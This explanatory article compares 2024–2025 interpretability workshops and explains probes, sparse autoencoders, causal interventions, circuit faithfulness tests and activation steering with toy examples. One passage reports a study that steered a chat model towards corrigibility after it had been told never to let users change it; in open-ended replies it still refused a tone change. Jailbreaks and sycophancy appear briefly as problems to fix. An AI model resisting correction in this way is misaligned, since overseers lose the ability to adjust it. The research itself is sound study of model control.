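# What counts as success in interpretability: the 2024–2025 workshops on model interventions, interpretable AI and actionable interpretability

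## The workshops compared and the terms they share

Interpretability is the study of how machine-learning models, especially the large language models behind chatbots, reach their outputs. These models learn their behaviour from data, so nobody has written it down as a program that a person could check line by line. Researchers try to explain that behaviour, but they disagree, sometimes sharply, about what counts as having explained it.

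Five one-day workshops in 2024 and 2025 set out different views of what counts as success in interpretability. All five took place at ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) or NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), two of the largest conferences in the field. Two of them dealt with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms that a trained network implements from its internal numbers. Foundation Model Interventions, or MINT, dealt with ways of changing the behaviour of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The organisers of Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future argued for models that a person can read from the start, and those of Actionable Interpretability wanted findings that people could use.

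### What a call for papers is evidence of

A conference workshop is a side meeting, usually held just after the main programme, on a theme that a small group of researchers has proposed. In *NeurIPS 2024 Call for Post-Conference Workshops*, Han, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) described the format as an informal venue for work in progress, with seven to nine hours of sessions, and credited good workshops with helping to "explicitly contrast competing frameworks". NeurIPS accepted 56 of 204 workshop proposals that year (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*).

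Organisers who win a place then publish a call for papers, which lists the topics they want, sets a page limit and a deadline, and usually explains how reviewers will judge submissions. Because the same people write the call, recruit the reviewers and make the decisions, the call is about as close as a young field gets to an official definition of good work. For example, the reviewer instructions in the MINT workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) put "alignment to theme" first in the list of strengths and weaknesses, and refer reviewers back to the call for the theme. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), issued for the second workshop, warned that the organisers would not accept papers that played down or left out significant limitations.

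Two workshops may look more different on their websites than their organisers' research is. ICML's workshop chairs advised proposers for 2025 that a topic such as "AI Safety" would probably not distinguish them from the competition, and that the first or second edition of a theme stood a better chance than a long-running series. Organisers therefore have a reason to emphasise what separates their workshop from others.

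A call for papers is even weaker evidence about the people who take part. These workshops are non-archival, so authors can send the same paper elsewhere afterwards, and a paper may be there only because its authors were going to the conference anyway. The best figure on the gap between call and contributors comes from the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose authors include all seven organisers, reports that 21.8% of submissions drew an objection from at least one reviewer that the work was not actionable enough. Because a single objection was enough to count a paper, the figure may overstate how many fell short. Still, a fair number of authors responded to the call with work that at least one reviewer thought did not meet its standard.

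Attending a workshop is no better a guide to what its participants think. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025) describes a full Sunday at the second mechanistic workshop, after which the blogger found it "hard to say what the prevailing wisdom was". According to the post, the main talks either focused on the method's recent difficulties or proposed a way past them. This is one visitor's impression, and nobody polled the more than 600 people who attended.

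### The five events

Dates, organisers and speakers below come from the conferences' own listings and from the workshops' websites. The aims are paraphrases.

| Workshop | Organisers | Stated aim | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanistic Interpretability**, ICML, Vienna, 27 July 2024 | Fazl Barez, Mor Geva, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Kayo Yin, Neel Nanda, Max Tegmark | Reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks into mechanisms a human can understand | David Bau (Northeastern), Asma Ghandeharioun (Google), Chris Olah (Anthropic) |
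| **Foundation Model Interventions** (MINT), NeurIPS, Vancouver, 15 December 2024 | Pau Rodriguez, Arno Blaas, Desi Ivanova, Sahra Ghalebikesabi, Yuki Asano, Katherine Metcalf, Xavier Suau | Understand foundation models well enough to control what they generate | Atticus Geiger (Pr(Ai)²R Group), Fernanda Viégas (Harvard and Google), David Ha (Sakana AI), Jacob Steinhardt (UC Berkeley) |
| **Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future**, NeurIPS, Vancouver, 15 December 2024 | Vinayak Abrol, Valentyn Boreiko, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Dotan Di Castro, Nave Frost, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Michal Moshkovitz, Bitya Neuhof, Lesia Semenova, Suraj Srinivas, Chhavi Yadav | Connect the sub-fields of interpretability, from short rule lists to foundation models | Cynthia Rudin (Duke), Rich Caruana (Microsoft Research), Jiaxin Zhang (Intuit), Tong Wang (Yale), Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) |
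| **Actionable Interpretability**, ICML, Vancouver, 19 July 2025 | Tal Haklay, Hadas Orgad, Anja Reusch, Marius Mosbach, Sarah Wiegreffe, Ian Tenney, Mor Geva | Turn findings about models into concrete improvements in AI systems | Been Kim (Google DeepMind), Sarah Schwettmann (Transluce), Byron Wallace (Northeastern), Eric Wong (Pennsylvania) |
| **Mechanistic Interpretability**, NeurIPS, San Diego, 7 December 2025 | Julius Adebayo, Andy Arditi, Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Stefan Heimersheim, Andrew Lee, Neel Nanda, Anna Soligo, Martin Wattenberg, Sarah Wiegreffe, Kayo Yin | Develop principled methods for analysing a model's internals and use them to understand its behaviour | Chris Olah (Anthropic), Been Kim (Google DeepMind), Sarah Schwettmann (Transluce) |

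The last row gives the revised date of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), but an earlier date is still in circulation. On 28 August 2025 the organisers announced that the workshop would take place on Saturday 6 December, and on 6 September they wrote that NeurIPS had moved it to Sunday 7 December. Sources also differ slightly on who the organisers were. The list above follows NeurIPS, while a copy of the workshop's own site omits Wiegreffe and adds two people, one of them in charge of operations.

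In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), the organisers described the event as the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability and a late sign that universities had begun to treat the subject as legitimate. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) accepted 93 papers. According to its successor's website, it received more than 140 submissions, so it accepted at most about two in three.

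MINT and Interpretable AI were held at the same conference on the same day but came from different traditions. MINT's organisers, in NeurIPS's *Foundation Model Interventions*, started from the problem of harmful and toxic output and proposed to reduce it by intervening on a model's internals. The organisers of Interpretable AI started from healthcare, criminal justice and lending, and held that explanations made after the fact may be unfaithful, meaning that they may not match what the model computes. They nonetheless invited mechanistic papers. Yadav (2024) circulated their call to a mailing list under a slightly different title, *NeurIPS'24 Workshop: Interpretability in Action*. Nanda took part in both workshops, giving a talk at Interpretable AI at three in the afternoon and sitting on MINT's panel at four.

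Two of the series have continued. ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the third in its series, followed in 2026. Its organisers' abstract gives the figure of over 600 attendees for San Diego. The second Actionable Interpretability workshop is on 9 October 2026 at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco, with the same seven organisers as the first.

### A toy network and six terms

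The calls for papers use a few technical terms that specialists already know. A toy example illustrates most of them.

Take a small network that sorts restaurant reviews into "recommend" and "do not recommend". It has three inputs: *f*, the number of words that praise the food; *s*, the number that complain of slow service; and *p*, the number that complain about the price. From these it computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

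h₁ = 2f − s − p

h₂ = 2s − 2p

score = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

The network outputs "recommend" when the score is above zero. The multipliers in these lines are the network's **weights**. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every review. The pair (h₁, h₂) holds the network's **activations**, the numbers it computes while processing one particular input. The same distinction holds in a language model, which has billions of weights, thousands of activations per layer for each word, and non-linear steps that the toy leaves out.

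If each kind of word appears at most once, there are only eight possible reviews:

| Words in the review | h₁, h₂ | Score | Output | h₂ − h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0, 0 | 0 | do not recommend | 0 |
| food | 2, 0 | 2 | recommend | −2 |
| slow | −1, 2 | −1 | do not recommend | 3 |
| price | −1, −2 | −1 | do not recommend | −1 |
| food, slow | 1, 2 | 1 | recommend | 1 |
| food, price | 1, −2 | 1 | recommend | −3 |
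| slow, price | −2, 0 | −2 | do not recommend | 2 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0 | do not recommend | 0 |

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether they contain particular information. To build one for slow service, they would run many reviews through the network, record the activations, label each review by hand and fit a rule. The rule "h₂ − h₁ is above 0.5" classifies seven of the eight reviews correctly. It fails on the last, where the three contributions cancel and leave the same activations as a review with none of the words.

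A probe can find information that the model contains but does not use, which matters for everything built on probes. Here, the probe separates complaints about slowness from complaints about price, but the network's output never depends on the difference because the score multiplies h₂ by zero.

**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Suppose the site's owner doesn't want to recommend restaurants with slow service, and fine-tuning shifts the last two weights from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The review with praise and a slow waiter now scores 1 − 2 = −1, as the owner wished. But a review that only complains about the price now scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the site recommends that restaurant. No other choice of those two weights would help, because the activations for the two reviews, (1, 2) and (−1, −2), are exact opposites, and any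 weights that make one score negative make the other positive. Only a change to the earlier weights could fix this. The organisers of the 2024 mechanistic workshop included the full-scale version of this problem, the unintended side effects of editing models, among their topics for discussion.

**Prompting** changes the input but not the weights. Adding two words of praise before the review that complains only of slowness changes the activations to (3, 2), the score to 3 and the output to "recommend". With a language model, the added text is usually an instruction in ordinary language. Prompting and fine-tuning are familiar and take little effort, and researchers use them as baselines, the simpler methods that a new technique must outperform to be needed.

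The toy network stores three facts in two numbers, so neither number represents a single fact. Researchers call this superposition, and many suspect that language models do it on a huge scale. They try to undo it with a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For the toy network, a good dictionary would have three entries, food (2, 0), slow (−1, 2) and price (−1, −2), and the SAE would rewrite the activations (1, 2) as food plus slow.

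That is not the only way to write them. Two parts food, two parts slow and one part price also add up to (1, 2). Training settles the matter by minimising a sum of two terms:

(error in rebuilding the activations) + λ × (total amount of all features used)

Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is sparser. λ sets how heavily training penalises long descriptions. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each dictionary entry stands for.

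The SAE has the same limitation as the probe. For the review with all three kinds of word, it would reconstruct (0, 0) exactly and list no features. Accurate reconstruction of the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the features account for what was in the input.

### Rival tests of success

We can use these terms to describe what the workshops' organisers were asking for. The toy network shows how differently the same work can be judged by their criteria.

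The organisers of the mechanistic workshops put recovering the algorithm first, and a proof that the network doubles the praise, subtracts the complaints and ignores h₂ would satisfy that aim. MINT's organisers cared about controlling behaviour, which here means whether an engineer can get the desired output without spoiling the others by adding something to h₁ while the network runs, or by changing a few weights. The Interpretable AI organisers argued for models that are readable by design, and their case is unusually strong here. Substituting the first line into the third gives a score of 2f − s − p, so a card listing the three weights would give the same verdict on every review, and there would be no need for a network that has to be explained.

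Actionable Interpretability judges a finding by whether it enables a decision that people would not otherwise have made, for a purpose other than interpretability. For example, a developer who learns that two very different reviews produce identical activations might add a third intermediate number before releasing the product. Beating simpler methods is a separate requirement, which the probe for slow service does not meet because a keyword search of the review gets all eight cases right.

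These tests do not correspond neatly to the five events. In July 2024 the organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop were already asking for cases in which their methods win a "fair fight" against baselines such as fine-tuning. MINT's organisers were looking for "actionable mechanisms" seven months before the Actionable Interpretability workshop (2025). In their call for papers, the organisers of that later workshop asked for comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting, and also invited papers that argued against the workshop's premise.

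Passing one test also does not guarantee passing the others. The finding that h₂ plays no part in the toy network's output is true and complete, but a developer who is content with the recommendations has no reason to act on it. The keyword search is the best available detector of slow service, but it provides no information about the network.

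## Reverse engineering as the aim

Reverse engineering a device means working out its design from the finished product. The organisers of the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop applied the term to neural networks. They defined their subject as turning the algorithms that networks implement into mechanisms people can understand, often by studying weights and activations to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as continuing a numbered list. The workshop's ICML listing also mentions a network's "internal structure", so a researcher who could only predict a model's outputs would not have met the aim.

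Success under this definition starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, for example that one component computes a certain quantity and another component uses it. Researchers then need causal evidence, which they get by changing the first component and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. The organisers wrote that good techniques would "ideally involve causally intervening on the model", and their main example was activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations during a run.

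Probes do not provide this kind of evidence, because they can pick up information that the network never uses, like h₂ in the restaurant example. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) made the same point with their own small network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, and proposed a test that exposes unused components.

### Swapping activations between runs

Geiger and colleagues explained their test with a network that adds three single-digit numbers. People can see that it gives the right totals, but not how it reaches them. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a component L₁, keeps the third number in another component L₂, and then adds the two. To check the claim about L₁, a researcher carries out an **interchange intervention**, which copies activations from one run into another:

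1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations of L₁. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but overwrite L₁ with the recorded activations and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

The prediction comes from making the same change to the hypothesised algorithm by hand. The output would instead stay at 6 if the network ignored L₁, rise to 15 if L₁ held the total of all three numbers, and come to 9 if L₁ held only the first.

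An answer of 12 does not show which two numbers' sum the component stores. Each number in the second run is three larger than its counterpart in the first, so the sum of any two would give the same answer: 4 + 5 + 3, 4 + 6 + 2 and 5 + 6 + 1 all make 12. Taking the recorded activations from a run on 4, 5, 9 instead would distinguish the original hypothesis, which still predicts 12, from the other two, which predict 15.

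Geiger and colleagues therefore required a match for every pair of inputs, and a corresponding check on L₂. The digits 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs for each component. If all the pairs match, the algorithm is what they call a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every change to a step of the algorithm has a counterpart inside the network with the same effect.

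In practice, researchers also have to find L₁, so they try many candidate locations. The quantity may not be represented by any single neuron. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the approach to the language model Alpaca, describes a version in which a step of the algorithm corresponds to a set of directions across many neurons.

Large networks rarely match the algorithm on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a network can answer every question correctly without following the algorithm researchers have in mind. In its example, a network with two true-or-false inputs gives the right answer for all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate steps, each tested on 16 ordered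 pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network gives the wrong output on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

Geiger and colleagues also tested a harder case, a dataset of artificial sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The labels came from an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, so there was already a candidate explanation of how a network might solve the task. A network based on the language model BERT got 88.5% of the hardest test items right, and an older type of network, an LSTM, got 46.3%. Swapping activations showed that the BERT network had partly adopted the phrase-by-phrase structure, while the LSTM had not.

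Nobody has such an algorithm to start from for most of what language models do. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, noted that one popular form of the method requires a hypothesis in advance, and that its scores do not show what is wrong with a hypothesis that fails.

### Faithfulness, and how a pass can mislead

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Researchers who study circuits usually measure something narrower, namely how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance on a task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote one version as

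faithfulness score = average over examples of |model's score − circuit's score|ᵏ

where k is 1 or 2, and a lower number means a more faithful circuit. If the model prefers the right answer by a margin of 3 and the circuit prefers it by 2.5, the gap on that example is 0.5. A small average gap means that the circuit and the model perform alike on these examples, which is less than showing that they work in the same way.

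The choice of examples matters a great deal, as the coincidence with 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 illustrates. In a more realistic case from Mueller, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a third that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may have almost the same effect, so a researcher could easily misidentify what either one detects.

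Interventions can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Some of the swaps in the true-or-false example do this, producing a combination of activations that no input could. Mueller cited another example, in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Researchers often "remove" a component by setting it to its average value, but here the average is the centre of the circle, a state the network never reaches. A model's behaviour in such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

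The organisers of the 2024 workshop listed "interpretability illusions" as a topic and asked which of the competing ways to validate an explanation the field should adopt.

### Six published circuits under test

Shi and colleagues worked on that problem and won the workshop's third prize. They treated a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A circuit is a subset of the connections between these nodes.

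After researchers cut a connection, the component at the receiving end still needs some input. They can feed it zeros or activations from a corrupted version of the text. For example, a model that reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73. The corrupted version replaces 1973 with 1901, which leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged but removes the need for a number above 73.

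Shi and colleagues then defined three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. With the tolerance that the paper used, the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is cut out, the performance of the remaining network should have no statistical relationship with that of the full model. If it does, some of the relevant machinery was outside the circuit.
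- Minimality: every connection should matter. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these were useless, and checked whether removing a real connection did more damage than removing one of the added ones.

The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. Two came from networks that researchers had compiled from a program, so the true circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

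| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled 1 | Reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled 2 | Work out what share of the input is the letter x | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | Continue a pattern seen earlier in the text | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a code comment | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | Finish "John gave an apple to" with "Mary" | fail | fail | fail |
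| Greater-than | Choose a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The results get worse as the models become more realistic. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models. The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, a larger language model but still tiny by 2024 standards.

The equivalence test may have been too harsh on some of these circuits. It counts how often a circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that does slightly worse on every example fails, while one that does far better on half of them and far worse on the other half passes. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones, and the results clearly show that the circuits contain something important to their tasks. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and docstring circuits were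 more faithful than random ones containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing an equally large random set of the remaining connections.

About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. More strangely, removing either GPT-2 circuit hurt performance more than removing the complete model when the replacement activations came from corrupted text, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

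The passes also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail to show a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests would miss a real one. They also warned that circuits are sensitive to changes in the experimental setup. The best-supported conclusion is that the published circuits were useful starting points, but most would not meet a strict standard for reverse engineering.

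### Causes that interventions miss

Mueller's paper, which received an honourable mention at the same workshop, raised a more basic objection. Most causal methods in interpretability assume that if a component caused a behaviour, changing the component will change the behaviour. Philosophers have known for decades that this assumption fails in some cases. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks arrive together. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so under this assumption neither rock broke it.

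Suppose the adding network keeps two copies of the sum of the first two numbers and uses whichever is larger. On 1, 2, 3, both copies hold 3. If a researcher sets either copy to zero, the network uses the other and still answers 6, so neither copy seems to matter. But replacing one copy with a 9 changes the answer to 12. This is why Mueller advised researchers to inject activations as well as delete them, and to count a component as a cause if either intervention has an effect.

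Even swapping can go wrong here. If the network is running on 4, 5, 6 and the researcher replaces one copy with the 3 from the other run, the network still uses the remaining copy, 9, and outputs 15, while the hypothesis predicts 3 + 6 = 9. The output matches the prediction only if the researcher replaces both copies at once. But testing all combinations of components in a large model is impossible, so Mueller suggested searching step by step, and first trying methods on toy models with built-in redundancy.

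How often real models contain simultaneous redundant causes is uncertain. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated them in a large language model, and that the effects of components that do the same thing usually add up, which makes each component detectable. A related problem is well documented, however, in which some attention heads do little until another head fails and then take over its function. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in 2023 when they worked out the indirect-object circuit, one of the six that Shi and colleagues later tested. Removing connections one at a time, as the minimality test does, could make both members of such a pair look unnecessary.

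Mueller's other objection is that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but it would be odd to conclude that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Similarly, an early component in a network may strongly affect a middle one, and the middle one may affect the output, even though changing the early component barely changes the output.

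A researcher who keeps only the components with a measurable effect on the output will lose some of the explanation. Mueller showed this with Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had mapped the circuit it uses to continue numbered lists. Their circuit included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not the earlier features that activate it. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's next word. This revealed that the earliest layer detected particular numbers, the next detected lists of numbers, and the one after that detected increasing lists.

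The rerun also found features for numbers inside citations, which may have had more to do with the example texts than with counting. Keeping every local influence would soon make a diagram too large to read, so researchers have to choose between a complete account and a comprehensible one. Some would accept losing a few components. Mueller replied that the losses may be systematic, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. He did not recommend giving up on interventions, since researchers can change anything inside a neural network, which few other sciences allow with the systems they study.

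### What the calls asked for

These two papers deal with whether an explanation is correct. The organisers of the 2024 workshop also wanted to know whether it was useful. In their list of topics, they repeated the criticism that the field relies on "cherry-picked, toy tasks". They suggested testing researchers' understanding by applying it to practical problems, such as making models less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

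The strong competitors in their "fair fight" included fine-tuning and representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's activations without first working out the mechanism. The call for papers added probes. Mechanistic researchers were therefore demanding useful results from one another well before the Actionable Interpretability workshop.

When the aim is reverse engineering, practical success is evidence that an explanation is right, but understanding remains the goal. That evidence is imperfect, because a developer can stop a jailbreak while being wrong about why it worked.

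Usefulness also had little influence on the selection. The workshop listed applications as one of six suggested topics and asked reviewers to judge originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop. None of the five prizewinning papers mentions a practical problem in its title. First prize went to a study of how language models represent categories and hierarchies, and second prize to a method for reading information out of activations. The remaining honourable mention went to a way to measure progress on dictionary learning, the family of techniques that includes sparse autoencoders, using models trained on board games.

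The organisers described their subject more broadly for the 2025 workshop. They welcomed papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them" and promised an "expansive view" of what that could include (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). The wording no longer refers to algorithms or reverse engineering. Training a probe to read the partial sum from L₁, without showing that the network uses that sum, would fall short of the 2024 definition but could fit the 2025 one.

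The shift between 2024 and 2025 is easy to overstate. The 2024 call already accepted any work that could be convincingly argued to move the field forward, including negative results and software. Five of the seven organisers from 2024 also helped run the 2025 workshop, so a rival group had not taken over. Standards also rose in some respects. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop told authors that reviewers would consider whether others could reproduce their work, and they invited replications and critiques, the kind of paper that Shi and colleagues and Mueller had written.

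The definition has since become broader still. The ICML abstract for the third workshop, in July 2026, defines mechanistic interpretability as "the study of how neural networks function". By then the organisers were building the programme around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) had already explained why his team at Google DeepMind was moving away from full reverse engineering.

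## Steering a model by changing its activations

MINT's organisers saw understanding models as a way to control them. In their NeurIPS abstract, they pointed to recent work that intervened on activations, or on a small part of the weights, to gain fine-grained control over harmful and toxic output. By this standard, an intervention succeeds if it changes the model's behaviour as intended.

The MINT workshop also welcomed papers that only explained a model. Its call covered analysis of how models work, interventions, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training only a few weights. It asked reviewers to consider significance, clarity and reproducibility, but did not specify how to show that an intervention had worked. Two papers at the workshop addressed this problem for steering, which changes a model's behaviour at run time by altering its activations.

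### Computing and adding a steering vector

The most common method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a polite and a rude version of the same request.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Subtract the average activations for the unwanted prompts from the average for the wanted ones. The result is the steering vector, v.
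4. Run the model on new text, and at that layer replace the activations h with h + αv. The number α sets the strength.

With n pairs, this comes to

v = (1/n) × sum over pairs of [h(wanted) − h(unwanted)]

h′ = h + αv

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can turn it on or off at any time. It also takes little data, often a few dozen pairs.

The restaurant network can be steered in the same way. Suppose the goal is to make it disregard slow service. One pair of reviews might be "food" and "food, slow", whose activations differ by (2, 0) − (1, 2) = (1, −2). Another might be "price" and "slow, price", which also differ by (−1, −2) − (−2, 0) = (1, −2), so the average difference is (1, −2). The length of v doesn't matter, because α can make up for it, so let v = (0.5, −1). For the review that praises the food and complains about the service, h = (1, 2). With α = 2,

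h′ = (1, 2) + 2 × (0.5, −1) = (2, 0)

These activations are identical to those of a review that only praises the food. Steering has removed the complaint and raised the score from 1 to 2.

But the network adds the same vector for every review, and each score goes up by 1. A review that mentions none of the three topics now scores 1 instead of 0, so the site recommends the restaurant even though the reviewer said nothing relevant about it. The same happens to the review with all three kinds of word.

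### Why strong steering damages text

With α = 10, the same review's activations become (1, 2) + (5, −10) = (6, −8). No real review produces activations like these, since both numbers normally lie between −2 and 2. Every score rises by 5, and the lowest was −2, so the site recommends every restaurant regardless of its review.

Something similar happens in a language model. During training, its later layers adapted to the activations that ordinary text produces, and a large α produces activations unlike these. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes the less fluent, more repetitive text that results to this drift. In support, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, after the first few layers, the lengths of the activation vectors at any one layer had a standard deviation of only about 2% to 8% of their mean. In the restaurant example,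 by contrast, α = 10 increases the length from 2.2 to 10.

One remedy is to shrink the steered activations back to their original length. That would turn (6, −8) into about (1.3, −1.8), which has a normal length. But this is very close to (1, −2), the activations of a review that praises the food and complains about the price, so steering would have replaced one complaint with another.

Experiments show the same trade-off. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that increasing α moved a model closer to each of seven target question types, but ratings for fluency and format fell at large values. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strength, while two others kept them at or below the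 usual length.

The usual tests can also miss damage caused by steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that exaggerating a personality trait in Qwen2.5-7B made its text incoherent sooner, and more abruptly, than suppressing the trait did. Drops in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict when the text would become incoherent.

Modest steering may do little harm. *Where to Steer* (2026) presents a method that chooses which layer to steer for each input. At a steering strength of 1, the method made the model more truthful and safer on open-ended questions, with no meaningful loss of fluency or coherence as rated by a language model.

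### Variants shown at MINT

Several posters at MINT replaced or refined simple addition. According to the NeurIPS programme, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger presented low-rank steering to overcome the limitations of steering vectors. In general, a low-rank method multiplies the activations by a matrix that acts along only a few directions. The size of the push can then depend on the input, so a review with a complaint can get a different push from one without.

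Joris Postmus and Steven Abreu used conceptors, a tool that Herbert Jaeger had developed for controlling recurrent neural networks (*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024)). A conceptor is a matrix computed from the activations that accompany a wanted behaviour. It works as a soft filter. Along each of its main directions, it keeps this share of the activation:

share kept = r / (r + 1/a²)

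where r is the average squared activation in that direction and a controls how strict the filter is. Suppose the wanted behaviour came with the activations (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Then r is 4 for the first number and 0.25 for the second. With a = 1, the filter keeps 80% of the first and 20% of the second, so (1, 2) becomes (0.8, 0.4). Adding a vector moves all activations by the same amount, whereas a conceptor mostly damps whatever was rare in the wanted examples. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) notes that researchers can also combine conceptors with logical operations such as "and" and "not".

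Emily Cheng, Marco Baroni and Carmen Amo Alonso presented linear control with guarantees. The earlier probe for slow service shows what this general kind of guarantee can cover. It flags a review when h₂ − h₁ is above 0.5. For (1, 2) the difference is 1, and the smallest change that lowers it to 0.5 gives (1.25, 1.75). A controller that makes the smallest such change whenever the probe flags a review, and otherwise does nothing, can guarantee that no flagged activations get through. The guarantee does not cover complaints the probe misses, such as the one in the review with all three kinds of word.

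Steering also works outside language models. In *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) altered the activations of MOMENT, a model of data that change over time, so that it produced a periodic pattern from a constant signal. They recommended intervening throughout the model instead of at a single layer.

### Requirements for a fair evaluation

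Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that researchers had mostly judged steering by subjective demonstrations. They set out four requirements for a fair evaluation:

- It should test the model in open-ended conversation, because that is how people will use it.
- It should consider the probabilities that the model gives to possible words, and not only the text it happens to produce.
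- Its scores should be comparable across behaviours.
- It should compare the steered model with the unsteered one.

Pres and colleagues illustrated the first requirement with corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. They instructed Llama 2 7B Chat never to let users change it, then used CAA to steer it towards corrigibility. The model chose "yes" when asked to authorise a more formal tone, with "yes" and "no" as multiple-choice options. When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

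The second example concerned myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. The steered model had to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. Steering had an effect even though the model chose to wait. At the word that decided its answer, it gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 39% each, so another sample could easily have gone the other way. None of the unsteered model's ten most likely words favoured taking the car now.

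Steering results are hard to compare because some measures work for only one kind of behaviour. Earlier researchers steered a model towards talking about weddings and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", but there is no similar set of words to count for honesty.

Pres and colleagues then tested CAA and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which uses probes to find attention heads related to truthfulness and shifts their activations. They built three datasets, on truthfulness, myopia and corrigibility, each from 50 open-ended prompts. Every prompt had two answers written by GPT-4, one that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. They measured how steering changed the likelihood of each answer, and concentrated on the hardest cases: the matching answers that the unsteered model found least likely, and the opposing answers that it found most likely. The results for the hardest quarter,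 on a normalised logarithmic scale, were:

| Method and target | Change for matching answers | Change for opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| CAA, myopia | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| CAA, more hallucination | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Good steering should make matching answers more likely and opposing answers less likely. ITI did both by the widest margin. Steering towards corrigibility or myopia made both kinds of answer less likely. A developer who only wants less toxic output might accept this result.

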